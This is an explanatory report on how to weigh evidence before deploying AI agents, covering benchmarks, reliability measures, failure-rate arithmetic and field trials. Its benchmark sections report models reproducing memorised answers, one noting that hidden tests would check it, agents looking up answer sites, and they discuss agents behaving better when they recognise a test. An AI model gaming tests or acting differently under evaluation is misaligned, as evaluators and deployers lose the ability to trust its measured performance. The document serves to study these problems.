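# Evidence standards and cost-benefit assessment for deploying AI agents

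## What is being decided when an AI agent is deployed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human direction. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a payment system. Most agents are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions the model selects, feeds the results back to it and keeps a record of earlier steps. Organisations already use agents to write software, process legal documents and coordinate hospital care. Developers, companies and governments are now deciding how widely to use them and how much evidence to require first.

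A retailer's refund desk shows how an agent differs from older tools. A chatbot can explain the refund policy, but a person still has to look up the order and send the money. Fixed automation can send the money without a person, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote in advance, such as refunding any item under £50 that the warehouse scans back in within 30 days. That rule doesn't cover a customer who writes that her parcel came late, half of it was broken and the courier has already paid her something. An agent can read her message, find the order, check the courier's records, ask for a photograph, decide on a partial refund, pay it and write back, without anyone setting the sequence of steps in advance. Larsen's World Economic Forum article, *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, describes this as the difference between autonomy (choosing what to do)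 and automation (doing what the program lays down).

How much an agent may do alone is a design choice. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's possible actions into three tiers: those it may take without review, those it may only propose to a human, and those it may never take. A refund agent might be allowed to pay refunds of up to £50 alone, required to propose larger ones to a clerk, and barred from changing a customer's bank details. Nobody can judge whether a refund agent is safe enough to use until those tiers are defined.

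### Release, adoption and public policy

Deploying an AI agent involves three decisions, though people talk about it as one. A developer decides whether to release the agent, an organisation decides whether to adopt it, and a government decides whether to permit or promote its use across a sector. Different people gain and lose from each decision.

The developer gains revenue and customers from a release. It knows the system better than anyone, but it doesn't know where the agent will be used, since one product may handle refunds for a shoe shop and claims for a health insurer. When the agent fails, most of the damage falls on the organisation using it and on that organisation's customers. The developer bears only as much of it as contracts, courts or bad publicity impose. Outsiders have little evidence to check the developer's judgement against. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent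 Index, a catalogue of deployed agents by Leon Staufer and co-authors, in which 25 of 30 agents had no disclosed internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing. They point out that undisclosed tests may well exist, but a retailer can't use those tests to decide whether to deploy an agent.

The retailer decides whether to adopt the agent. It saves staff time, and customers with simple cases may get their money sooner. If the agent pays refunds that it shouldn't, the retailer loses money and will notice in its accounts. But customers lose the money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, and many of them will give up without complaining. A retailer that judges the agent by its own accounts will therefore tend to overrate it. Staff are also worse off, either because they lose hours or because the agent leaves them only the angriest cases.

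A government can permit agents in a sector by leaving the law alone or changing it, and it can also promote them, as the UK does. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes an ambition to embed AI across the whole economy, and the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* names payments by agents as an emerging use. The hoped-for gains, mainly growth and better services, are spread thinly over the public, as are the harms, which can reach people who never chose to deal with an agent. Larsen warns that failures in tightly linked agents can spread across networks, a problem that no single retailer has to think about. The same fault in every shop's refund agent in the same week would be a matter for the regulator, even though it would be only a nuisance in one shop.

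Evidence that suits one of these decisions may be nearly useless for another. A developer's test scores measure the system in general, so they are a poor guide to how it will handle one retailer's orders. Good results at that retailer are also weak evidence about a sector full of firms with worse records and fewer staff to check them. Larsen notes that developers understand the system while adopters hold the data and know the setting, so a realistic evaluation often needs both.

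The adopter first has to decide whether the job needs an agent at all. Arora and colleagues propose six criteria, most of which a task should meet: the steps can't be laid out in advance, the information is messy, the work involves acting on several systems, someone can tell whether it is going well before harm occurs, limits such as approval gates can contain the damage, and the team can name beforehand a measurable advantage over the existing method. Some conditions rule out an agent regardless of these criteria, including a fixed workflow that already does the job adequately and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes.

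They try the criteria on two invented cases. An agent that reviews computer code against style rules fails because the rules are explicit and a simpler system would do. An agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes, on condition that it cuts delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. It passes despite the stakes because only a clinician may take the dangerous steps of signing a discharge order or sending instructions to a patient. The framework draws on the advice of two senior practitioners, and nobody has yet shown that teams using it choose better. It is still a useful check on the refund desk. Routine returns fail it because the £50 rule already handles them, so only the unusual ones are a good reason to use an agent.

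### Three levels of evidence

If the retailer goes ahead, it can ask whether the agent can process a refund correctly, what the agent costs to run, and whether the refund desk works better with it once people have supervised and corrected it. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) separates these levels and argues that each needs its own measurement. Passing a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, shows that an agent is capable under test conditions, but not that an organisation gained anything from using it.

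Their own experiment shows that agents with similar completion rates can use very different amounts of resources. They gave the same 100 tasks to two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 23 tasks measured in more detail, both completed 26%, but OpenClaw typically took about three times as long and used about nineteen times as much memory at its peak. A buyer who compared only completion rates would have thought the two products equivalent. Comparing only resource use would also be misleading. On 18 of the 23 tasks, NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw with fewer resources, but both agents failed ten of those 18.

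*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which about a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

The effect on outcomes is the hardest to measure and the one adopters care about. It depends largely on oversight cost, the human time and money spent checking, correcting and supervising the agent. In a hypothetical example, a retailer's clerk needs six minutes to handle a refund request. With an agent handling the requests, the clerk spends one minute checking each one and another fifteen repairing each one that went wrong. If one in ten goes wrong, the clerk spends an average of two and a half minutes per request, less than half the original time. If one in three goes wrong, the average is six minutes, so the retailer saves no time and also pays for the agent. An agent that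 gets two in three requests right could still have a respectable benchmark score.

### Comparing, undoing and proving

An agent's contribution is the difference between the results with the agent and what would have happened without it. If the agent settles 80% of refund requests and the old rule settled 60%, the agent's contribution is 20 percentage points, though sellers like to quote the 80%. The right baseline is the best realistic alternative, which may be an improvement on the existing process, such as a better-written rule or a chatbot backed by a clerk.

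Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, because each request goes through only one process. A randomised trial addresses this by randomly assigning requests to the agent or the existing desk. Otherwise, staff would probably send the agent the easy ones, and it would look good for that reason alone. With enough requests, the two groups start out alike, so a later difference between them is due to the agent. Such trials can show that people's beliefs are wrong. Salman and colleagues cite one in which 16 experienced programmers expected early-2025 AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer with them, although raw figures from a later study point to speedups with newer agents.

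Reversibility is how far anyone can undo a deployment and its effects, and how much effort and money that takes. It can differ a good deal between single actions and the whole arrangement. The retailer can usually correct a mistaken refund, but it can't recall a customer's address once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. Switching the agent off is easy in the first week. It is expensive a year later, when the clerks have left and no one remembers how the courier disputes worked, even if every refund can still be corrected.

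The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence. Either those who want to deploy an agent must show that it is good enough, or those who want to restrict it must show that it does harm. When evidence is thin, as it mostly is for agents, the side with the burden tends to lose, so the choice of who bears it can decide the outcome before anyone has measured anything. That choice would hardly matter if evidence were plentiful. The 20% threshold in the hospital example places the burden on the team that wants the agent. Arora and colleagues insist that the team set the threshold in advance, because otherwise the team could call almost any result a success.

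### Why agents are harder to assess than earlier software

Most of what lets testers trust a payroll program doesn't apply to AI agents. A payroll program gives the same output for the same input and doesn't change until someone installs a new version, so testers can work through its cases and rely on the results for years.

Agents are difficult to assess partly because they act on outside systems. The refund agent depends on the courier's website, the bank's payment service and whatever customers choose to write, including messages from people trying to trick it. A test environment can imitate these only in part. The agent's mistakes also end up in other people's systems, where restoring a backup won't remove them. The system under test therefore includes the tools, memory, users and surroundings as well as the model, which is why Larsen argues that real assurance comes from testing under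 conditions that mirror actual use.

The models inside agents also change every few months, and a harness or a set of instructions can change overnight. A developer may replace the model halfway through a trial of 90 patient episodes, making it unclear which version of the agent the result applies to. Arora and colleagues propose that teams retest after each model upgrade, checking the agent's accuracy, the limits on its authority, and the points where it must call a human. Even in the research comparison of OpenClaw and NanoBot, the records for the main set of tasks identify the products by name but lack complete details of versions and model settings.

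Errors can also compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the task without an error is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it drops to about 36%. Real agents can do better than this, because a good harness checks results and retries, which recovers some failures. They can also do worse, because later decisions may rest on an earlier false belief about the situation, as Salman and colleagues point out. If the refund agent picks the wrong order at step two, it may carry out the remaining eighteen steps correctly for that order, and the log will look fine to a clerk who has one minute to check it.

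### How widely organisations use agents in late 2026

The most direct figures come from the survey by McKinsey, which also sells advice on AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said in 2026 that they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions that it is not a count of firms.

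Official statistics are more reliable but mostly don't separate agents from other AI. ONS, the UK's official statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, but its published breakdown by technology has no category for agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has a single category for "virtual agents or chat bots", although agents and chatbots are the two technologies that most need to be counted separately. About 28% of the businesses using AI selected that category, or about 5% of all businesses. A UK government survey in early 2025 did cover agents, and Technopolis Group, one of the contractors, reported that they were the least used technology among the 16% of businesses using any AI. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham,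 2026) reports that the share of businesses using any AI had risen to 32% by the 2026 survey.

Figures for overall AI use set a rough ceiling on agent use. In the United States, just over 21% of businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed, so the share formally using agents must be lower. But most businesses are small, and counting firms understates how many people work alongside AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, put use at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, and at 32% when it weighted firms by employment. Results depend even more on who answers the survey. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Workers may also use AI that their employer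 hasn't formally adopted. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* bases its title figure on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, though delegating a task need not involve an agent.

Even among the AI-using businesses in the ONS figures, only 10% described their use as extensive. Finance has moved faster than most sectors, and Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports a global survey in which more than half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had gone beyond a pilot. Most of these firms have yet to decide whether to deploy agents widely, meaning across an organisation, a sector or the public.

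## What can tests before deployment show?

An agent benchmark consists of tasks, a test environment to do them in, and a program that scores the results. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes. τ-bench (tau-bench), which tests customer-service agents, is similar to the refund desk example. One part simulates an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as an earlier flight, and the agent has the airline's policy rules and access to a database of bookings. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records, and changes or cancels bookings. When the conversation ends, the scoring program compares the database with the state it should be in, and the agent passes only if the two match.

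SWE-bench Verified tests programming in a similar way. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source software projects, and each is a reported problem that the project has since fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the scorer runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should now pass. The other checks that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work.

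Once someone has built a benchmark, running it is fairly cheap and every agent faces the same tasks, so it is a good way to rule out weak agents. A retailer can reject an agent that fails half the airline tasks before it deals with any customers. A high score is harder to use, because there are several ways for an agent to score well and still do the job badly.

### Errors in the scoring

Some benchmarks mark correct work as wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists the errors, which include wrong passenger details. It also lists answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed those tasks.

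OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They judged that 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible. In one, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Even if all the unaudited tasks are sound, the faulty ones make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that between 5% and 10% were faulty.

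Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would reject. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. METR asked them to review 296 changes written by five AI models and to judge each one as they would in their normal work. Nearly all the changes had passed the automatic tests, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written them.

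On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a margin of error of about five points. That figure is corrected for the maintainers' strictness. METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Without the correction, the gap is 34.9 points. The corrected figure is fairer because a reviewer who rejects a third of good human work will also reject some good AI work.

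Some rejections were only about style. In others, the change didn't fix the reported problem, or it broke other code that the tests didn't cover. METR notes that the agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises after review, so better instructions or a second attempt might close much of the gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer models may do better, but a test suite will still check only what somebody thought to test.

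The two kinds of error fall on different tasks, and nobody knows their balance for a new agent, so they don't cancel out. A version of the METR problem also arises at the refund desk. If an agent pays the right refund without checking who the customer is, it leaves the database in the correct state and passes. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example and argue that testers should examine the whole record of an agent's actions as well as the final result.

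### Tasks that differ from the job

Even a perfectly graded benchmark measures performance only on its own tasks. In METR's sample of SWE-bench Verified, the original human fix changed about 17 lines of code on average, while tasks in an earlier METR comparison averaged more than 500 lines. An agent's success rate on the short tasks is a poor guide to its performance on the long ones, particularly if its errors compound.

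Test conditions also differ from real use. Rabanser and colleagues simulated some of these differences by making a fifth of tool calls fail, changing the format of the data and rewriting instructions in the careless style of real users. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording caused more trouble. In the corrected results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original success rate when the same request was worded differently. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks, which any agent that pays out money can expect.

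A benchmark also becomes easier once its answers are public. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which the models had evidently seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends others, including private tests. A retailer can use its old refund requests as a private test if it has never published them and knows the right decision for each.

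The same reasoning by GPT-5.2 contains the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior," which shows that the model had identified the task as a test. Princeton's team found a related problem in its set-up for GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web searches and file reading. Some file paths included the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that held the answers. The team removed the name from the paths and blocked the websites.

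Looking up answers inflates a score, but testers can stop it once they notice. An agent that follows the rules more carefully when it recognises a test would be much harder to deal with, because more tests of the same kind would only produce more good behaviour. These two cases show that models can pick up the clues they would need to recognise a test, though neither shows a model behaving better as a result. Test environments usually contain plenty of these clues, such as invented customers and bookings that all date from the same week.

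### Different results on the same task

Two very different agents can have the same success rate. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 80% of a retailer's refund requests and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every request. If a tester runs each request five times, the first agent passes all five runs on 80% of requests, but the second does so on only about 33% (0.8^5). The retailer can find out which requests the first agent fails on and send those to a clerk. With the second, any request might go wrong, and two customers with identical requests may get different answers.

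Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have made the most thorough attempt to measure this. They published a first version in February 2026, and the final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each of the 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks five times, then calculated twelve measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | What the measures cover | Range across the 15 agents |
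|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same types of action, same order of actions and same cost on repeated runs | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Success despite tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score combining both | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | 0.77–1.00 |

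Consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that passes all five runs of a task scores 1, one that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome because it failed so consistently, while an agent that completed half of the tasks scored 0.55.

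The main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Success rates ranged from 16.7% to 80%, while the overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. This is partly because the researchers designed the measures so that greater accuracy wouldn't raise them automatically. Robustness, which makes up a third of the average, also had little room to rise because it was already near its maximum for most agents, so the individual measures are more informative than the overall score.

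For the refund desk, the most useful measure is probably discrimination, which is the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence reports would score 0.5. The most accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 80% of the time but scored only 0.54. If the retailer sent a clerk only the requests on which this agent reported low confidence, the clerk would catch hardly more errors than by checking the same number of requests at random. Another agent succeeded 74.6% of the time but scored 0.75, and might well be the better choice.

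Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters among mostly good behaviour. The best agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks and the worst in about a third. On the airline tasks, the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the breaches, so these figures contain some errors. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and a better harness might improve the results.

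### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

A severe failure, such as emailing the whole customer database to a stranger, is a rare error that does many times the damage of an ordinary mistake. A firm can learn almost nothing about such failures from average scores. It would like to know how much a long run of tests without one should reassure it.

Suppose the agent fails severely in a share p of cases, and each trial is an independent draw from the cases it will meet in use. The chance of getting through one trial cleanly is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

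(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 trials. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 clean trials. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. If one trial ends in a severe failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n and the firm needs about 47,000 trials in all.

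Most benchmarks are tiny by this standard. An agent with a perfect record on the 26 corrected airline tasks could still have a failure rate of 11%. Running each task five times doesn't turn 26 tasks into 130, because the repeated runs involve the same customers with the same problems. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research, that unpredictable errors would stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that accuracy takes 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure.

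A retailer with 200 refund requests a day would need 150 days to collect 30,000 of them. Someone would have to check every one, and a model upgrade during that time would restart the count. A simulator could get through 30,000 conversations much faster, but the result would then apply to simulated customers rather than real ones.

The rule also depends on assumptions that often don't hold for agents. Rabanser and colleagues explain that reliability engineers traditionally start from a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that none of these is settled for agents. For example, trials drawn from last month's refund requests may not represent next month's.

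The trials usually aren't independent, either. Suppose a tester produces 30,000 conversations by making 100 small variations on each of 300 basic complaints. If a severe failure depends on the type of complaint and not on the wording, the tester has effectively run only 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. Customers aren't independent either. Once somebody finds a message that tricks the agent into paying, other people can copy it, and a failure that occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations may become common within days.

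The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If the scoring program misses half of all failures, a record with no detected failures supports only a limit of 6/n.

The same arithmetic applies in aviation, which aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by trial alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Regulators instead require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and engineers work through the ways a system could fail and set a target probability for each. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, because there is no agreed list of the ways it can fail. But a firm can do it for some of the software around the model. If the retailer puts its £50 refund limit in the payment system instead of in the agent's instructions, ordinary tests can check the limit. It then holds whatever the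 agent tries to do, although the agent could still issue many wrong refunds below £50.

### Automatic tests as release gates

Many firms use automatic tests as a release gate, which a change must pass before it goes into production (the live systems that customers and staff depend on). Some firms release any change that passes the tests, while others also require a person to approve it.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of readers of VentureBeat, a technology news site. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed some production changes on automatic tests alone or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%, made up of 32% who already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were working towards it. The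 share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The fall looks too big to be an accident of sampling. August had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations that deploy agents, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine points. But that margin applies only to random samples, and these were two separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. The groups also differed in composition, as the share of people with the final say on buying AI was 44% in July and 53% in August. That doesn't explain the fall, because the figure for those people alone dropped even further, from 88% to 61%.

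Earlier results give another reason for caution. Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reprints an earlier VentureBeat survey of 157 enterprises, apparently from June, in which two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. That share seems to have gone from about 67% to 75% to 56% in three months. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organisations that fully trusted automatic evaluation nearly tripled between June and July. Large organisations rarely change their release policies that quickly, so the surveys are poor evidence of a trend, though they are reasonable evidence that firms are divided about removing human approval.

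A survey's wording affects its results at least as much as its timing. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) reports a survey by Caylent, a cloud consultancy, in which 98% of enterprise leaders said they would let agents make production changes on their own "under specific conditions". Respondents could imagine whatever safeguards they liked, so few had reason to refuse.

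The August survey also asked how well pre-deployment tests work. Among respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% reported that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed with customers in the past year. The experience is therefore common, but the figure is not a failure rate, because it counts organisations rather than agents or features. A firm that released fifty agents and had one fail this way counts the same as a firm whose only agent failed.

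Rabanser and colleagues recommend that firms set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves the test environment, and raise them as the agent gets more freedom to act alone. They don't propose specific numbers. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be reliable enough to draft refunds for a clerk to approve, but far too unreliable to pay them itself. A firm could start by recording how every agent that passes its tests performs afterwards, since that is the only direct evidence of whether the tests separate good agents from bad ones.

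## Do agents deliver the benefits claimed for them?

In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomised trial of a customer-service agent on its Taobao marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that the agent made the work slightly faster, but that customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chats it handled. Few other randomised trials have tested an agent on real customers.

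### A randomised trial at Alibaba

Taobao's support staff are remote gig workers who answer customers by text, usually about three at a time. A rule-based chatbot takes each enquiry first and passes on whatever it can't settle. Alibaba's system classified 5.8% of the chats that reached staff as eligible for an AI agent, because they involved standard problems. The agent handled these chats while a worker supervised and could take over. A monitoring program also called the worker in if the agent couldn't handle a request or the customer became frustrated.

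The trial covered 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of the workers had the agent and 345 did not. The researchers, one of whom works at Alibaba, measured how each group's results changed from the first two weeks of August, when nobody had the agent. The system classified both groups' chats by eligibility in the same way, so the researchers could compare eligible chats between the groups.

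Across all chats, the agent cut the average duration by 3.2%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. A repeat contact, in which the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, followed 43% of chats. In eligible chats alone, the agent cut the average duration by 16.8%, but it also lowered the average rating by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The average rating across the whole trial was 3.57.

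Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made no material difference to whether customers' problems got solved, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Their main estimate is that repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points for eligible chats, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. The rise was statistically significant when they analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day.

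The researchers also grouped the agent's 11,069 chats by how they ended and matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the control group had handled alone.

| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Change in duration | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| The program called in the worker for a technical reason | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
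| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The program called in the worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The durations in the table are exact conversions of the paper's logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues instead read the logarithms directly as percentages, which is nearly right for small changes but overstates the 48% saving as 64.6%.

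The agent saved time only in the chats it finished alone, which were about a third of the total. Every other kind of chat took longer than it would have if a person had handled it from the start. The chats the agent finished alone also account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings, even though those customers came back no more often than usual. Wang and colleagues think these customers disliked how the agent communicated, not its solutions.

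Human supervision worked well for technical problems. Ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as if a person had handled the whole chat. It worked badly for frustrated customers. The program usually called the worker in late, and workers then sent fewer messages, asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions than they did when they took over a technical problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats could no longer be saved. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier and got better results.

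These comparisons are less reliable than the overall ones because nobody can randomly assign customers to become frustrated. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the customer, worker and conversation, but the customer in a matched control chat may still have been calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a person a low rating too. The 0.41-point fall doesn't have this problem because it comes from the random assignment of workers.

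The agent also improved chats it did not handle. Workers who had it finished their ineligible chats 1.8% faster, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. The agent probably reduced their workload, since they switched away from these chats less often. The improvement is small, but ineligible chats were 94% of the total. By a rough calculation, they account for more than half of the time saved, which a firm would miss if it measured only the agent's own chats. Their higher ratings also offset the lower ones on eligible chats.

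None of this shows whether the agent saved Alibaba money. A chat's duration includes time when the worker is busy with other customers, so shortening a chat doesn't save an equal amount of the worker's time. Alibaba also paid workers the same for an eligible chat whether or not the agent did the work.

The trial ended on 31 August, and Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the next day. It may have followed the results as they came in, but it had no time for a full analysis. Earlier that year, it had moved just as quickly with an AI assistant for support staff, which it launched to everyone the day after a four-week trial with 5,940 newer workers (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). Once every worker had the agent, there was no comparison group. The seventeen-day trial was too short to show whether customers get used to an agent, or whether workers who mostly supervise one lose their skills.

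### METR's two trials with programmers

METR, the group that asked maintainers to review AI-written code, has twice tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

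In the trial that Salman and colleagues cite, developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

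Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were difficult for AI because they averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that the developers already knew. Becker and colleagues expected better results on small or unfamiliar projects, and from later models.

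The result is out of date for current tools, since agents have improved a lot since early 2025. Its finding about self-reports has held up better, although people don't always overestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers did one simple, self-contained task 56% faster with an AI tool but estimated their gain at only about 35%.

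METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the raw results in February (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so even at face value the data don't establish a speedup.

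METR doesn't take the results of its developer study at face value, because reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to participate. Among those who did participate, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

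Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. In a progress report on the same period, METR states more firmly that recent models cause "material acceleration".

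Wide adoption can therefore eliminate the control group even when nobody intends it. At Alibaba, management removed the comparison by giving everyone the agent. In METR's second trial, the developers removed it themselves, starting with the people and tasks that had the most to gain. A firm that waits to measure an agent's benefits until its staff depend on it may be unable to measure them.

The refusals are some evidence that agents help, but they don't prove that agents save time. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, and some found that working with AI took less effort. Less effort is a benefit, though an employer paying for speed may not consider it one.

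METR has suggested several ways to fix the method, such as shorter trials with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding any but would make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

### Three UK trials of Microsoft's Copilot

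Three UK government trials show how far a study's design can shape its result. All three tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts, summarises and searches inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and they took place within the same six months. Depending on the trial, a reader could conclude that Copilot saves 26 minutes a day, 19 minutes a day or no useful amount of time. Copilot as tested was an assistant, not an agent, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do.

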